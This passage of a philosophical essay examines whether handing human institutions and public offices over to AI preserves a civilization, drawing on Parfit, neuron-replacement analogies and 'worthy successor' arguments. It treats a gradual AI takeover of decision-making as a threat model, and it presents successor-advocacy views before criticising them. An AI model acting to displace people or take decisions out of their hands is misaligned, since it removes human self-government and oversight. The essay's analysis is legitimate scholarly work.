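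According to Parfit (1982), the survival of a nation just consists in continuities of population, territory, culture and politics, which are partly matters of degree. He thinks this is obvious about nations, though many people find the same view hard to believe about themselves. Parfit (1973) gives the example of the Norman Conquest of England in 1066. It may be unclear whether the nation survived, but once we know how the continuities weakened, "there is nothing left to know."

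He also argues that Relation R, rather than identity, is what matters in survival. *What Matters in Survival* defines Relation R as psychological connectedness and continuity with the right kind of cause. Unlike identity, it can branch. If a person divided into two people, each might have everything that matters in survival, although one person can't be identical with two.

On this approach, nobody would need to ask whether a society after a handover was still the same civilization. It might keep much of what matters. It might also branch into a human line and an AI line, and nobody would need to say which was the real one. In an early paper, Parfit suggests that our bafflement about such cases may be "only the bafflement of our concern". Some of the unease about whether AI successors would be "us" could have the same source.

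This is the most convincing of the repairs as an account of survival. It also corrects a careless form of the criticism, that a handover must be bad because it would produce a different civilization. But it is less reassuring than it appears, because the continuities can weaken separately.

| Continuity | England after the Norman Conquest | A country after AI takes over every public office |
|---|---|---|
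| Territory | The same | The same |
| Population | Mostly the same | The same, at least at first |
| Culture | French at court, English among most people | Depends on how much of it people still make |
| Politics | A new king and almost entirely new great landowners | Perhaps the old procedures, with no people in office |

Someone who averaged the rows might say that the country had kept about three-quarters of itself, but the average would hide that the missing quarter was self-government. Two people could agree on every entry and still disagree about how much had survived, because one cared mostly about territory and the other about self-government, and Parfit's approach doesn't settle their disagreement.

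Parfit's argument also sets no stopping point. Each operation in his spectrum differs very little from the one before, but at the far end nothing of the original person is left. A handover that never stopped would likewise leave nothing of the original civilization. Parfit's claim that there is nothing left to know doesn't settle whether the change was good. For example, the English landowners who lost their estates had no reason to care whether the question about the nation's identity was empty.

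### Building replacements to match

The remaining way to repair the argument is to meet the conditions on purpose. A country with too few young workers, for example, might have good reason to try if it wanted to replace retiring nurses and inspectors without changing its hospitals or inspectorates. Developers would then have to match more than each person's output.

| What to preserve | What to record about present staff | A possible test |
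|---|---|---|
| Responses to unusual requests | What each person does with improper orders and hard cases | Give staff and software the same cases, and compare them case by case |
| Separate judgement | How often colleagues disagree, and about whom | Follow one applicant or one order through every office |
| Links to other people | Who hears complaints, who spends the wages, who could strike | Trace what stops flowing when the person leaves |
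| Pace | How long colleagues need to check the work | Measure the time they spend on each decision |
| Noticing mistakes | Where errors come to light, and who acts on them | Plant known errors and count how many someone corrects |

Most of these tests are feasible, and employers could use several of them now. Rare situations are the hardest to cover. If software matches the staff in 3,000 randomly chosen cases without a failure, a tester can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than one case in 1,000. An office that handles a million cases a year could still have nearly 1,000 failures a year. Those failures might also cluster in the kind of case that matters most, such as an unlawful order, which might never turn up in a random sample. Testers would have to invent such cases, and they would miss any they didn't think of.

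The people who do the job now are also the standard for comparison, so a firm that dismisses them all loses its means of checking the replacement later. It could keep some of them as a control group, but it would then have to decide what to do when their views changed. People's views on punishment, or on who deserves help, shift over the decades, partly because people argue with each other. Software that perfectly reproduced the judgements of 2026 would be a poor match by 2050. A faithful replacement's judgements would have to change as people's would have, and no test today could confirm that they will.

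Faithfully reproducing an old pattern also costs money. Doerig and colleagues note that feedforward networks often need many more neurons than networks with loops to do the same thing. They think brains have loops because a brain has to fit inside a skull and run on a limited supply of energy. By analogy, making a new kind of part reproduce an old pattern may take more resources than letting it work in whatever way suits it. This isn't always true, since feedforward networks are more efficient for recognizing images. But employers who held AI workers to human speed would lose much of the benefit of using them.

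Firms that preserved their human organization would compete with rivals that didn't have to. Suppose two groups of firms start at equal size. One reorganizes around AI and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other preserves its human organization and grows by 5 per cent. The second group would produce 28 per cent of the combined output after 20 years and about 9 per cent after 50. The preserved part of the economy could become small without any of its firms going bankrupt.

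This repair is therefore most promising where competition is weak. A country's courts and parliament don't compete with faster or cheaper rivals, so a government could require separate judges, human jurors and slow procedures without giving up very much. Armies and exporters do face foreign rivals, so preserving their organization would probably need an agreement between countries. Preserving the courts alone would help only if the rest of society still had reason to obey them.

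### Changes that the argument doesn't condemn

If the repair fails, the neuron-replacement argument supports no conclusion about the handover, including that it would be harmful. Many good changes would fail the argument's conditions. The abolition of slavery, for example, changed who could own property, leave a job or testify in court, so reformers required to preserve their society's organization would have had to keep slavery.

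A handover might also improve things. AI officials might take fewer bribes, and a shared screening model might reject fewer good applicants in total. Judging whether these gains outweigh the losses requires evidence about the particular change. The neuron-replacement argument would have made that evidence unnecessary if its conditions had held.

The failure of the analogy also doesn't support objecting to AI systems only because they are made of silicon. Chalmers argues that function is the only principled place to draw the line, since the chemistry of living neurons changes constantly too. Mogensen and others dispute this for consciousness. But dishonest bookkeeping software and averaged incomes caused trouble because of what the systems did. People who did the same things would have caused the same trouble, as staff did when they averaged incomes by hand.

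### Successors who need no continuity

Some people who welcome AI successors would consider all of these repairs unnecessary. They claim that an AI civilization would be good in its own right, perhaps better than ours, not that it would be ours in another form. Moravec's talk of machine "progeny" suggests this view, and Daniel Faggella, a more recent advocate, wants people to aim for a "worthy successor" to humanity.

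The view deserves serious consideration. Parents don't usually want exact copies of themselves, and a child's worth doesn't depend on carrying on the family business. Our human descendants in 10,000 years may share few of our values or customs, but most people would still be glad if they flourished. An advocate can ask why a kind, curious and happy AI descendant should count for less. Refusing to care about such a being because of what it is made of or where it came from looks like prejudice. Over the centuries, people have come to recognize the interests of many whom their ancestors ignored.

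However, the view needs evidence that the successors would have lives worth living. Chalmers's argument would supply some for ems, who are copies of particular brains, but none for systems that merely do people's jobs. Block's machine shows that sensible conversation isn't proof of a mind. Someone who values a future of conscious successors one and a half times as much as a human one, and a future of unconscious machines at nothing, should prefer replacement only if the chance that the successors are conscious is above two-thirds. If they value the conscious successors' future 100 times as much, a chance above 1 per cent is enough.

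So a great deal depends on how much better the successors could be, and critics object that advocates have no sensible way to measure that. If the measure is complexity, a string of random symbols has the most on one standard definition. If it is entropy, a thin cloud of gas scores very high. Faggella uses his own term, "potentia", for what he hopes successors would have more of. An advocate can avoid the objection by giving up a single scale and relying on ordinary judgements about compassion or wisdom. That is more plausible, but by ordinary judgement the people and places that already exist also have value, and such judgements don't easily yield a figure like 100.

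Another objection is that successors might not last. Evolution has given living things habits that help them survive, and a more intelligent species without those habits could die out. This is a weaker reason for caution, because capable AI systems could study what they lacked and try to supply it, provided they wanted to.

None of this requires a choice between people and AI. If AI systems can have good lives, that is a reason to make room for them and treat them well, and a future with both would still contain conscious beings if the AI systems turned out not to be conscious. An argument for removing people, or for taking decisions out of their hands, needs further support, because even being kinder than people would not entitle AI systems to what belongs to people.

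Advocates can reply that people might freely choose to hand over their roles or have fewer children, rather than being forced out. Real consent would answer much of the objection. But Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms and governments towards AI whether or not their members want it, and people who have already lost their bargaining power would have little chance to refuse.
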